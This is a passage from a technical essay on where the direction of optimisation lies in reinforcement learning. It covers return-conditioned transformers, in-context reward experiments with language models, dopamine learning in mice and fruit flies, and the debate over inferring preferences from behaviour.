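Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) turned the proposal into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. They asked one agent trained on a simulated moon landing for many different returns, and the returns it obtained correlated with the requests at about 0.98. Some agents, though, failed to produce very low returns on request, because the algorithm has a second source of direction in how it selects and collects episodes. It keeps only the best episodes for training, and it explores by requesting returns between the average of the top episodes and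 one standard deviation above it. An engineer who wanted an agent to minimise return thoroughly would have to keep the worst episodes and request returns below their average.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. Their *Decision Transformer* predicts the next action from the return still wanted, the situation and the recent past. After every step, the program subtracts the latest reward from that return. A user can request a return of 1 for success or 0 for failure.

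The Decision Transformer paper includes a test that separates the effect of requesting a return from the effect of imitation. An agent passes through three rooms and earns a reward for reaching the door in the last room only if it picked up a key in the first. All the training data came from agents moving at random, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 such runs, a network that imitated them without a requested return succeeded 1.6% of the time, while the Decision Transformer, given a successful return as its target, succeeded 94.6% of the time. A network that imitated only the successful runs, also without a requested return, reached 95.1%. Imitating only the failed runs would have trained the network to fail. The direction of optimisation can therefore be set by the requested return or by the selection of training data.

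The requested return matters more than the transformer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simpler network by Emmons and colleagues that also takes a requested return. This network matched the Decision Transformer on most of a standard set of robot-movement tasks with far fewer parameters.

### When the request does not set the direction

A request works only if the network responds to it. Srivastava and colleagues found plain networks very unreliable when they simply placed the request beside the other inputs, and they got better results with designs that made it hard to ignore. Chen and colleagues reported a high correlation between requested and obtained returns on every task, with a nearly perfect match on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. But when Yang and Zhang (2026) tested several Decision Transformer variants in *Return-to-Go Is More Than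 a Number*, the returns obtained were often far from those requested, and on HalfCheetah they hardly changed with the request. Differences in the data may explain some of the disagreement, since a network trained on episodes that all score about the same can't learn what a low return requires.

Yang and Zhang's remedy reintroduces a sign into training. They train a second network to estimate the value of each action, then change the requested return slightly and compare the estimates for the old and new actions. The loss includes a penalty only if the higher request leads to an action with a lower estimated value. Reversing this condition would teach the policy to respond to higher requests with worse behaviour. They also note that an older remedy, training the policy to raise the estimated value directly, improves scores but makes the policy pursue high returns whatever the user requests.

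Even a network that responds perfectly may not maximise the average return. According to the economics survey, when outcomes depend on chance, requesting a high return favours actions with a small chance of a very high return. Suppose button A always yields 3, and a new button C yields 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0, for an average of 1. Every 10 in the record followed a press of C, so a user who requests 10 gets a program that always presses C and averages 1. Every 0 also followed a press of C, so requesting 0 produces the same behaviour. To get the highest average, the user has to request 3.

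*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) avoids this by comparing the request with an action's expected return. No button averages more than 3, so by this measure a request for 10 is infeasible and the closest match is A. The paper treats any gap between the expected return and the request as an error, even when the policy returns more than the user wanted. Whether such a policy acts as a maximiser or a minimiser therefore depends on the target someone chooses.

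Users can also request that one number be high and another stay within a limit. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses a transformer that receives two requests, one for reward and one for a safety cost such as the number of collisions. Users normally request the highest reward in the data and set the cost at the safety limit. The network receives both numbers in the same way, and only the values users choose determine that reward is good and cost is bad. In the paper's tests, the actual costs often differed from the requested ones, so some policies exceeded the limit and others were needlessly cautious.

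### Learning what a reward means

Butlin stresses that in an ordinary policy-gradient method, a reward does not affect how the network processed the preceding input. Some systems, however, receive past rewards as inputs and can learn to use them in either direction.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) traces this line of work to two papers from 2016, one by Duan and colleagues and one by Wang and colleagues. Wang's version is an example of meta-learning, or learning to learn. It uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. With each new observation, the network also receives its previous action and the resulting reward. An outer learning rule, an actor-critic method, trains the network on many related tasks, and the experimenters then freeze its parameters. The network still improves with practice on a new task, because its internal activity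 now does what parameter updates did before.

The two-button example shows how the outer rule determines the sign of the inner one. Each task lasts ten presses, and a coin toss decides which button yields 3 and which yields 1. The best strategy is to press either button, then stay with it after a 3 or switch after a 1, which earns an average total of 29. An outer rule with a plus sign trains the network towards this strategy. An outer rule with a minus sign trains it to switch after a 3 and stay after a 1, which earns an average of 11. Once frozen, both networks adapt quickly to new tasks, the first towards the higher reward and the second towards the lower.

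The number that the network receives is only a code for the payout, and a blue light and a red light would work just as well. If the experimenters show it 1 when the payout is 3, and 3 when the payout is 1, during outer training, but the outer rule still uses the true payouts, the network learns to stay with a button after receiving a 1, and its presses are as good as before. If they make the same swap after freezing the parameters, the network still responds to each number as it was trained to, so it settles on the button that really yields 1.

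Laskin and colleagues developed algorithm distillation, a variant without an outer reward in which a transformer imitates records of other programs learning. Each record runs from clumsy early attempts to skilled late ones, so to predict the next action well, the transformer must predict improvement. Song and colleagues report that the trained transformer also improved on new choice problems in which the best options were the opposite of those in its training, so it had evidently learned to follow the rewards and not just memorised which options were good. Its direction comes from the records, so if the recorded programs had been minimisers, the same imitation rule would have produced a transformer whose rewards fell with practice.

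*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes a method that learns the update rule itself. A rule-making network takes an agent's rewards and predictions as input and outputs targets towards which the agent's own network moves. Outer training adjusts the rule-making network so that agents using its targets collect more reward across many games. The sign with which the inner rule uses a reward is therefore learned, but people still choose the sign of the outer rule. Reversing the outer sign would favour rules that lead to low scores. On many games, a rule that prevented learning might meet that reversed objective almost as well as one that trained agents to score low, because an untrained agent already scores close to the minimum.

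### Rewards shown to language models

A large language model can also receive rewards as text. After each attempt, a program adds the answer and its score to the prompt, and the model answers again with unchanged parameters. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Usually nobody has trained the model for this loop, so its tendency to treat a high reward as good comes mainly from pretraining on human writing, and perhaps from later training as an assistant.

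Song and colleagues put the word "Reward" before each score and alternated between two instructions, one to try something different and one to produce the best response based on the highest-scoring earlier ones. On a puzzle where the player must make 24 from four numbers, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 49% when it made independent attempts and a checker picked the best. The scores came from GPT-4.1 itself, which rated how promising each step looked. Performance dropped when every reward was 0. The direction is partly in plain words, because one instruction mentions the highest reward. Song and colleagues did not try reversing the scores or asking for the lowest.

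Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) reversed the feedback in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*. Their models sorted customer queries into 77 categories (the Banking77 test) or other requests into 150 (CLINC150), without being given a list of the categories. The feedback was a sentence on whether the answer was correct, with some praise or encouragement. In their more stable method, each prompt included a random tenth of the earlier attempts. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

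| Feedback in the prompt | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| True feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Reversed feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Attempts without feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Correct attempts only, with feedback | 66.0% | 81.4% |

Reversing the feedback lowered the model's score by 18 points on one test and 13 on the other, so the model did use the feedback. A model that fully relied on the reversed feedback would have become a minimiser, avoiding the right categories and scoring close to zero, but this one still scored higher than it had without any earlier attempts. Monea and colleagues describe the gains from reversed or missing feedback as negligible. That fits their simpler method, which shows the model every attempt, but the gains in this table are between 11 and 20 points. Perhaps the earlier attempts help by showing the model what the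 categories look like, whether or not the feedback is accurate.

The method in the last row gets its direction from the program around the model rather than from the learning rule. An ordinary line of code in that program keeps only attempts with rewards above zero, which removes every wrong attempt before the model trains on it.

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) found an even weaker effect in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, which tested models on programming problems and simulated science experiments. They reversed each reward by subtracting it from the sum of the highest and lowest possible rewards, so the best attempt appeared to be the worst. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model did much better when it was shown earlier attempts than when it wasn't, and it improved almost as much with reversed rewards as with true ones. Randomising or omitting the rewards also made little difference.

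Kwon and colleagues then kept the earlier attempts the same and changed only the rewards shown beside them, using six models and 30 problems from each of two programming tests. Of the 360 combinations of model and problem, 213 showed no improvement over working without earlier attempts. Another 133 improved but did at least as well with random or reversed rewards as with true ones, and only 14 did best with true rewards. The figure of 14 probably understates the role of reward, because the study counts ties as evidence that reward did not matter. If rewards had no effect and there were no ties, true rewards would have come first in about a third of the 147 improved cases, or 49, so a count of only 14 suggests that many cases were ties.

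Their measurements of copying are more informative. They took the best and worst of ten earlier attempts at each problem and counted how often the model wrote the same program again.

| What the prompt contains | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier attempts | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Attempts without rewards | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 2.5% | 3.0% |
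| The same, with this attempt's reward reversed | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Every change caused by the rewards is in the direction expected from reinforcement, with a high reward making the model more likely to repeat an attempt. True rewards make the worst attempt rarer and the best more common, and reversing an attempt's reward undoes this. But including a bad attempt in the prompt makes the model more likely to repeat it, and a low reward removes only part of that increase. The reward's effect on the probability the model gives to an attempt was at most 14% of the effect of showing the attempt. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its rate from 3.0% to 13.2%, far more than any reward did.

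Song's and Kwon's results are hard to reconcile fully. Kwon and colleagues tested only smaller or mid-range models. Their prompt for the science experiments told the model to imitate high-scoring attempts and avoid low-scoring ones, so a missing instruction can't explain the whole difference. The tests also differ. Song and colleagues set every reward to 0, which labels every attempt a failure, whereas reversal still leaves some attempts looking better than others. Both results would fit if pretraining supplies the correct sign but the sign has a strong effect only in some models and tasks.

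Engineers can avoid relying on the model to interpret a number. *TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, in which a language model compares several attempts at the same task and proposes a small edit to an agent's instructions. The program then adopts or rejects the edited instructions according to the rewards they earn on separate test tasks. Across six benchmarks, this raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by an average of 24.4 percentage points without changing its parameters. An engineer could reverse the sign in the adoption test by changing one line, but the model would still propose improvements, so the reversed test would probably reject most of the useful edits and keep the occasional bad one. To minimise reward thoroughly, the engineer would also need to change the instructions for the model that proposes the edits.

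### Where each method keeps its sign

| Method | Where the direction lies | Effect of reversing it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Sign of the learning rule | Minimiser |
| Q-learning | Maximum in the choice and in the target | Minimiser if both change; a negative step size makes the estimates diverge |
| Actor-critic | Sign of the actor's update | Minimiser; reversing the critic instead makes its estimates diverge |
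| Planning with a learned model | The search's preference for high predicted returns | Minimiser without retraining, as far as the model is accurate |
| Imitation of selected episodes | Which episodes the program keeps | Imitation of the worst behaviour |
| Return-conditioned imitation | The return requested at run time | Low returns, if the data include them and the network responds |
| Meta-learning and learned update rules | Sign of the outer learning rule | An inner rule that favours low rewards |
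| Algorithm distillation | The learning records it imitates | Rewards that fall with practice |
| Language model shown rewards | Wording of the prompt, read through pretraining | Smaller gains or a slight shift in what it repeats; no minimiser in the tests above |
| Edited instructions | The test for adopting an edit | Mostly rejected improvements, unless the proposals change too |

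## How reinforcement gets its sign in animals

Animals have no source code in which an observer could look up the sign of their learning rule, so psychologists started from behaviour. They called an event reinforcing if the actions before it became more frequent, and they argued for decades over whether this definition explained anything. Neuroscientists have since traced some of these changes in behaviour to synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell acts on another.

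### The law of effect

The psychologist Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats learn to escape from boxes, stated the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). When an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with that situation, and those that bring discomfort become less firmly connected. Greater satisfaction or discomfort changes the connection more, and delay reduces the change. Thorndike expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if its box opened one second later, but almost certainly never to learn if the box opened 500 seconds later.

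Thorndike defined satisfaction by behaviour rather than by feeling. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. It need not be good for the animal, and his examples for humans include overeating and drunkenness. He also denied that needing a behaviour helps to produce it, arguing that relief from a difficulty only strengthens whichever connection led to the relief.

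Later behaviourists, including B. F. Skinner, dropped satisfaction and called an event a reinforcer if it strengthens the responses that come before it. This looked circular to critics. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, gave the critics' version of Thorndike's definition: "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman thought this was probably not entirely fair, but agreed that there was a problem, because usually only a learning experiment can fully establish that an event is satisfying, and the satisfaction then can't explain the learning. Thorndike's group had assumed that hearing "Right" or winning a little money was satisfying.

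### Meehl's reply

Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, answered with a story about a Martian who has no notion of pleasure and watches a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. Turning right brings it closer to a green wall, to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also twists the rat's body to the right and leads to a knotty wooden box and a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these consequences one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter, and that they matter much less to a rat that has just eaten.

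This establishes a law about one maze. The Martian then tries the seeds with other behaviour and finds that they also strengthen lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling. Meehl calls a reinforcer trans-situational if it strengthens every response the species can learn. The Weak Law of Effect holds that all reinforcers are trans-situational. The Strong Law adds that every learned increase in a response depends on a reinforcer. Neither law follows from the definition of a reinforcer, and experiments could refute either. Meehl compares this with physics, where defining force as whatever accelerates a mass does not imply that an electric current will deflect a compass needle.

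The law has exceptions. A very hungry cat would hardly learn to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box, even for a reward of food. Meehl attributes this to a much stronger competing response, eating the liver. That is reasonable if someone can show the strength of the competing response independently, but without such evidence the same kind of explanation could excuse any failure of the law.

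The law about the maze is not circular even without transfer to other tasks, because the seeds could have made no difference there. Transfer makes the law useful, because someone who has seen seeds strengthen a right turn can predict their effect on lever pressing before the rat has touched a lever.

The claim that a positive sign favours higher scores would also be empty if "positive sign" meant only "whatever makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent". For REINFORCE, the claim has content because anyone can read the sign in the update and calculate its effect before training starts. For an animal, the nearest substitute is Meehl's procedure of finding the direction in one task and predicting it in others.

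That procedure requires varying one consequence at a time, as the Martian did. In the three-button program, rewarding button C also made B slightly more likely, so someone who watched only B might attribute the increase to whatever happened after B. Even a careful behavioural experiment can't separate the sign of the reward from the sign of the rule, because reversing both leaves every button press unchanged. The experiment shows that seeds strengthen a response in a hungry rat, but finding out how requires measurements inside the brain.

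### Dopamine in the mammalian striatum

Some midbrain cells in mammals release dopamine, a chemical that influences how synapses change. They fire steadily at roughly 1 to 8 impulses a second. An unexpected reward causes a short burst of faster firing, and the absence of an expected reward causes a pause. A firing rate can't be negative, so the steady rate acts as a baseline. Bursts and pauses resemble the positive and negative advantages computed by a training program.

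These cells mainly target the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select and start movements. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* describes the two types of cell that make up most of the striatum. One type has D1 dopamine receptors and belongs to the direct pathway, while the other has D2 receptors and belongs to the indirect pathway. In the classical model, which *Synaptic mechanisms modulate the spatiotemporal dynamics of striatal direct pathway neurons* summarises, direct-pathway cells promote movement and indirect-pathway cells inhibit it.

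Dopamine has opposite effects on learning in D1 and D2 cells. Using slices of mouse brain, Shen, Flajolet and colleagues showed in 2008 that synapses on both types can strengthen or weaken, but that D1 receptors favoured strengthening and D2 receptors favoured weakening. A pause in dopamine therefore makes it easier for synapses on D2 cells to strengthen. Lee, Lodder and colleagues (2021), in *Cell-type-specific asynchronous modulation of PKA by dopamine in learning*, tracked PKA, an enzyme involved in synaptic change, while mice learned. It responded to rises in dopamine in D1 cells and to falls in dopamine in D2 cells.

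D2 receptors can detect a fall in dopamine because they bind it about a hundred times more tightly than D1 receptors do, so the steady background level already occupies many of them. *The critical balance between dopamine D2 receptor and RGS* models how the cell responds to that fall. Background dopamine must inhibit an enzyme inside the cell strongly enough, and a pause in dopamine must lift enough of that inhibition. In the model, both happen only when the cell has the right proportion of D2 receptors to RGS, a protein that shuts off their signal.

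A little arithmetic shows how the two cell types could produce one signed update. Let d be the departure of dopamine from its baseline, G the strength of an active synapse on a D1 cell, and N the strength of one on a D2 cell. In the simplest version, in which synapses only strengthen,

change in G = α × max(d, 0), and change in N = α × max(−d, 0).

If the tendency to act is G − N, it changes by αd. A burst raises it by increasing G, and a pause lowers it by increasing N, so neither synapse ever gets weaker. This result depends on the D2 cells suppressing movement. If they promoted it, the tendency would be G + N, and a disappointing outcome would make the action more likely, just as a good one does.

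Experiments on slices of mouse striatum support the part about pauses. Experimenters used flashes of light to keep dopamine release steady at five pulses a second, then interrupted it. Interruptions as short as 0.4 seconds were enough for stimulated synapses on D2 cells to grow. A one-second burst had no detectable effect on these synapses compared with steady release, though with only 12 slices, a small effect could have gone undetected.

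The same experimenters taught living mice that a tone signalled a reward. The mice then licked in response to other tones too, and this generalisation depended on D1 receptors. When the other tones came without a reward, dopamine dipped and the mice learned to ignore them. Blocking the machinery that strengthens synapses in D2 cells impaired this second step. The mice also stopped licking when the original tone no longer brought a reward, but this change involved neither dopamine dips nor D2 cells. Similar declines in licking can therefore have different causes, and of these two, only the one involving dopamine dips fits the equations above.

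Experiments by Kreitzer and colleagues, described in the 2025 review *Surprises From the Basal Ganglia*, also used light to activate each pathway directly. Mice repeated actions that switched on their direct-pathway cells and avoided actions that switched on their indirect-pathway cells. The light was the same in both cases, so the pathway determined whether it worked as a reward or a punishment.

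That result comes from the part of the striatum nearer the midline. In *Direct and indirect dorsolateral striatum pathways reinforce different action strategies*, Vicente, Galvão-Ferreira and colleagues (2016) studied the neighbouring region towards the side, which is important for habits. They found that stimulating either pathway there could reinforce an action, though the two pathways supported different ways of acting. "Surprises From the Basal Ganglia" adds that learning and decision-making can change the pathways' functions, and even reverse them. Labelling D1 cells "reward" and D2 cells "punishment" is therefore a useful approximation near the midline but a poor guide to the striatum as a whole.

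The receptor on a cell does not fully determine how its synapses change. *Modulation of the glutamatergic transmission by Dopamine*, a 2015 review, discusses a form of synaptic weakening that requires D2 receptors but also appears in D1 cells. One possible explanation is that dopamine acts on a third type of cell, which releases acetylcholine and influences both D1 and D2 cells. Reynolds, Avvisati and colleagues (2022), in *Coincidence of cholinergic pauses, dopaminergic activation and depolarisation of spiny projection neurons*, found that lasting synaptic change requires a rise in dopamine to coincide with a pause in these acetylcholine-releasing cells and with electrical activity in the receiving cell. Dopamine also varies with things other than reward, so this requirement could prevent synapses from changing with every fluctuation.

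### Reward and punishment in the fly

In fruit flies, reward and punishment both work largely by weakening synapses. This happens mainly in the mushroom body, a brain structure in which each odour activates a small set of cells called Kenyon cells. These connect to output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. The connections lie in separate compartments, each with its own dopamine supply. The fly learns about the odour whose Kenyon cells are active, and the compartment that receives dopamine determines whether the memory is good or bad.

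In *Heterosynaptic Plasticity Underlies Aversive Olfactory Learning in Drosophila* (2015), Hige, Aso and colleagues presented flies with an odour while activating particular dopamine neurons. The flies learned to dislike the odour, and the synapses that carried its signal to an output neuron became weaker. Turner, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2015) that the average drop was around 80%. The weakening was specific to that odour and depended strictly on the order of the odour and the dopamine neuron activation.

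An ordinary punishment has a similar effect. *Aversive Learning and Appetitive Motivation Toggle Feed-Forward Inhibition* describes an experiment in which flies smelled one odour for a minute while receiving 12 electric shocks, then a second odour for a minute without shocks. A control group smelled the same odours without any shocks. When the researchers measured an output neuron called MVP2 within about an hour, it responded less to the odour that had been paired with shocks.

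Whether such a loss makes the odour more attractive or more aversive depends on what the output neuron does. *Mushroom body output neurons encode valence and guide memory-based action selection* reports that flies moved towards light that activated the output neuron MVP2, and away from light that activated certain output neurons in other compartments. Dopamine had the opposite effect, producing aversive memories in MVP2's compartment and attractive ones in the compartments of the repelling neurons. This pattern held in general, though not for every neuron.

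Suppose an odour drives approach and avoidance equally, with a strength of 10 each, and that dopamine cuts the synapses in one compartment by 80%. (Turner's figure comes from aversive learning, so using it for reward is an assumption.)

| Compartment that receives dopamine | Approach drive | Avoidance drive | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| That of the approach neuron | 2 | 10 | −8 |
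| That of the avoidance neuron | 10 | 2 | +8 |

In the fly, an attraction can grow because a synapse has weakened. Thorndike's *Animal Intelligence* suggests a simpler mechanism, in which synapses become closer when their effects favour the nerve cells and looser when they don't, so a stronger habit would always mean a stronger synapse.

The order of events can reverse the synaptic change even within a compartment. Handler, Graham and colleagues (2019), in *Distinct Dopamine Receptor Pathways Underlie the Temporal Sensitivity of Associative Learning*, recorded neural activity and behaviour together while varying the timing of odour and dopamine. They could create an association on one trial and reverse it on the next. NYSCF's *In Determining Disgust vs. Attraction, Timing is Everything* explains that a fly comes to like an odour that precedes a reward, but soon loses the attraction if the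 odour starts to come after the reward. The synapses changed in both directions along with the behaviour. Handler and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to timing to two dopamine receptors that act through different pathways inside the cell.

This makes sense as prediction, because an odour is a useful sign of food only when it comes before the food. It also means that the same chemical can either weaken or strengthen the same synapses.

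Even with the timing fixed, dopamine does not weaken every active synapse. *Dopamine-Dependent Plasticity Is Heterogeneously Expressed by Presynaptic Calcium Activity across Individual Boutons* (2023) examined individual contact points on Kenyon cells. Calcium signals, which help control how much transmitter a contact point releases, rose at some points and fell at others, even along what was probably a single fibre. The direction depended on how strongly each point had responded at the start. Calcium is only one influence on a synapse, so these results are consistent with the overall weakening that Hige and colleagues measured, but they show that this weakening is an average across synapses.

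### What a synapse's sign leaves out

Dopamine's effect on behaviour depends on how the synapse changes and what the receiving cell does. The table shows how this applies in the main cases and omits the exceptions.

| Event | Dopamine | Synapse | Receiving cell | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse: outcome better than expected | Burst | On a D1 cell, strengthens | Promotes the action | Action more likely |
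| Mouse: outcome worse than expected | Pause | On a D2 cell, strengthens | Inhibits the action | Action less likely |
| Fly: odour, then shock | Release | Weakens | Promotes approach | Odour repels |
| Fly: odour, then reward | Release | Weakens | Promotes avoidance | Odour attracts |
| Fly: reward, then odour | Release | Strengthens | Promotes avoidance | Attraction reverses |

Neither the dopamine column nor the synapse column alone is enough to predict the behaviour. In the fly, dopamine release accompanies both attraction and repulsion, and strengthening a synapse makes an action more likely in one row and less likely in the next.

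In REINFORCE, each parameter's component of ∇log π(a) is positive if raising that parameter makes the action more likely and negative if it makes the action less likely. The two-button program therefore learned the same thing even when raising θ made A less likely, and a single overall sign is enough to describe the rule.

Dopamine gives a synapse no such derivative. It reaches many synapses at once and carries no information about whether a particular one promotes approach or avoidance, so each synapse's learning rule must already match the wiring. Natural selection presumably produced this match. If a mutation connected MVP2 to the avoidance circuits and changed nothing else, shocks would still weaken the same synapses, but the fly would become less inclined to avoid the odour paired with them.

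In animals, the claim about sign holds only if "the sign of the learning rule" means the effect of the whole chain on behaviour. Reversing any one of the dopamine signal, the local rule or the role of the receiving cell would reverse what the animal learns, and reversing any two would restore it, just as two minus signs cancel in training software. Whether a synapse becomes stronger depends on both the dopamine signal and the local rule, so a biologist who has measured this still needs to find out what the receiving cell does.

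## Whether direction belongs to the program or to the machine

Reversing the signs of both the rewards and the learning rule leaves REINFORCE unchanged, so we can't tell from behaviour alone whether it maximises a score or minimises the score's negative. The same ambiguity applies to agents that have stopped learning, where it can be stated exactly.

### Two descriptions of one policy

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour. They usually assume that the agent chooses well, with at most random mistakes. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without knowing how rational the agent is.

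They split the agent into a reward function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all the agent's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy π exactly in every situation, but sees neither R nor p. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

Every planner p has a negative, −p, which does with a reward function whatever p would do with the opposite one:

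(−p)(R) = p(−R).

If p picks the action with the highest reward, −p picks the one with the lowest. Giving the negative planner the negative reward function brings back the original policy:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

Whenever a pair of planner and reward function (p, R) is compatible with a policy, (−p, −R) is too. The proof does not depend on how well p plans, so it covers forgetful and biased planners as well as perfect ones. The table gives three descriptions of a program that always presses button A. The usual payouts are divided by ten to fit the permitted range.

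| Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Picks the lowest reward | −0.3 | −0.1 | A |
| Presses A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | A |

The planner in the last row ignores its rewards, so any reward function at all would fit there.

Watching the program for longer can't settle which theory is right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that theories that make identical predictions keep the same relative probability whatever the data. The difference still matters to anyone who wants to help the agent, because an assistant will press A on the agent's behalf if it believes the first row and B if it believes the second.

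Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a short instruction that puts a minus sign in front of each part. If that instruction has length c, then

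K(−p, −R) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

Applying the instruction twice restores the original pair, so the inequality also holds with the pairs exchanged. The two complexities therefore differ by at most c.

The size of c depends on the computer language, and one could invent a language in which any chosen pair has the code "0". Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" language, in which such instructions are short, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

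Even a small c can matter, because a standard way of turning simplicity into probability halves a theory's starting probability for each extra bit of length. A difference of 10 bits would make one description about 1,000 times as probable as the other, and no observation could change that ratio. But which description is shorter depends on the language. A language with a built-in instruction for finding a maximum favours the first row of the table, while control engineers, who minimise costs, might design one that favours the second. A preference for simplicity may therefore break the tie, but only through the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the agent.

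Counting running time as well as length doesn't help much. At worst, the negated pair needs an extra step or two each time the planner looks up a reward. If this doubled the running time, a measure that adds the logarithm of the time to the length would rise by one bit.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less formally, that the description of a person that most people would accept is more complex than descriptions like the table's last row, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They argue that people agree about what others want because they share such assumptions, which they did not learn from observation alone.

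### The same wires

In 2019 Veedrac, an online commenter discussing this result with Armstrong, moved the question from descriptions to hardware. Computers commonly store a number with a fractional part as a size and a separate sign bit, which is 0 for positive and 1 for negative. Engineers could have chosen the opposite convention.

Veedrac imagined a simple chess program that uses such numbers only to score positions and compare the scores. An ordinary version picks the move with the highest score. A second version negates every score and picks the lowest, which makes it a negative planner with a negative reward function. This second version runs on a machine with the opposite sign convention. The table shows both versions choosing between two moves.

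| | Ordinary program, usual convention | Negated program, opposite convention |
|---|---|---|
| Score of the first move | +3 | −3 |
| What the machine stores | Sign bit 0, size 3 | Sign bit 0, size 3 |
| Score of the second move | −1 | +1 |
| What the machine stores | Sign bit 1, size 1 | Sign bit 1, size 1 |
| What the search looks for | Highest score | Lowest score |
| Move chosen | First | First |

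The two machines store the same bits. The circuit that finds the higher of two numbers under the usual convention finds the lower under the opposite one, so the comparison also activates the same wires. Veedrac asked in what sense the difference between a rational and an "anti-rational" program could then exist in the machine rather than in someone's model of it, and described the argument as sketchy.

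The argument holds for a program that only adds and compares stored scores, but multiplication would break the match. Under the usual convention, positive numbers have a sign bit of 0, so the circuit produces a 0 from two 0s when it multiplies them. Under the opposite convention, positive numbers have a sign bit of 1, so their product must also have a 1, which requires a different circuit. If the program discounted a score by multiplying it by 0.9, the two conventions would therefore need different wiring, though the program would still choose the same moves.

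### A stance or a fact

Veedrac objected that Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that a minus sign adds almost no complexity to a description, but not that it adds as little to a physical system. Veedrac did not infer that preferences are unreal. In Veedrac's example, a program that walks downhill on a height map is about as complex as one that walks uphill on the map's negative, but a physical system that descends a real mountain can be much simpler than one that climbs the mountain's inverse. A ball can descend by rolling, whereas a machine that climbs the inverse would first have to survey the mountain and work out what the inverse is. In the same way, a person who skilfully pursues a good outcome might be simpler than one who pursues a bad outcome and reliably fails.

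Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replied that the statement "this agent has these preferences" is an interpretation that someone adopts for a purpose, not a description of a fact about the world. The idea extends the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which one predicts an object's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works well for a program that plays Go, but for a planet it works better to treat the object as atoms that obey physical laws. Armstrong's preference stance allows the agent to be irrational, and its purpose is to find out what the agent wants so that someone can provide it. The description in the table's last row is excellent for prediction but useless for that purpose.

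Armstrong argued that preferences feel like plain facts because of how people evolved. Humans understand one another by using their own minds as models, and their goals evolved together with this ability. Interpreting people's preferences is therefore easy for a human, but the interpretation may be complex for an observer without the same machinery. Similarly, "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning, though it is far more complex than electromagnetism. According to Armstrong, a superintelligent AI could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and it would not be wrong.

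Veedrac answered in the comments on *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* with an analogy to temperature. Some things are objectively hotter than others, but a scale could give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, and neither choice is much simpler. Someone who set out to maximise the number might therefore end up cooling things. Temperature is real even though the scale is arbitrary. A reward function is likewise a way of putting numbers on preferences, so proving that many reward functions fit a person does not prove that the person has no definite preferences. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of agony, and held that anyone who denied this would be factually wrong.

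Armstrong still denied that a generic outside observer would find any specific set of preferences in people, and thought it was enough that people can define their preferences through empathy and reflection. An AI would need to interpret people the way humans do before it could reach the same answer. Veedrac then argued that an observer that fully understood conscious experience would find an objective sense in which people like some things more than others. The exchange ended without agreement.

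The analogy is right about signs. Anders Celsius's original scale put boiling water at 0 and freezing water at 100, and reversing the scale did not change how hot anything was. But temperature has a direction because heat flows from hotter bodies to colder ones, whatever numbers people assign. For the analogy to work, preferences need an equivalent of heat flow. Veedrac's candidate is experience, since misery seems to be bad in its own right and not just something that people avoid. This does not explain why evolution made animals pursue what feels good instead of what feels bad, a puzzle that Veedrac raised but could not solve. It also does not help with a chess program, which presumably feels nothing.

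Armstrong's position has a gap too. Many pairs are compatible with the same behaviour, so behaviour doesn't single out one of them. But all these pairs produce the same behaviour, and whatever they have in common is a fact rather than a stance, which might include a direction.

### One gate, two functions

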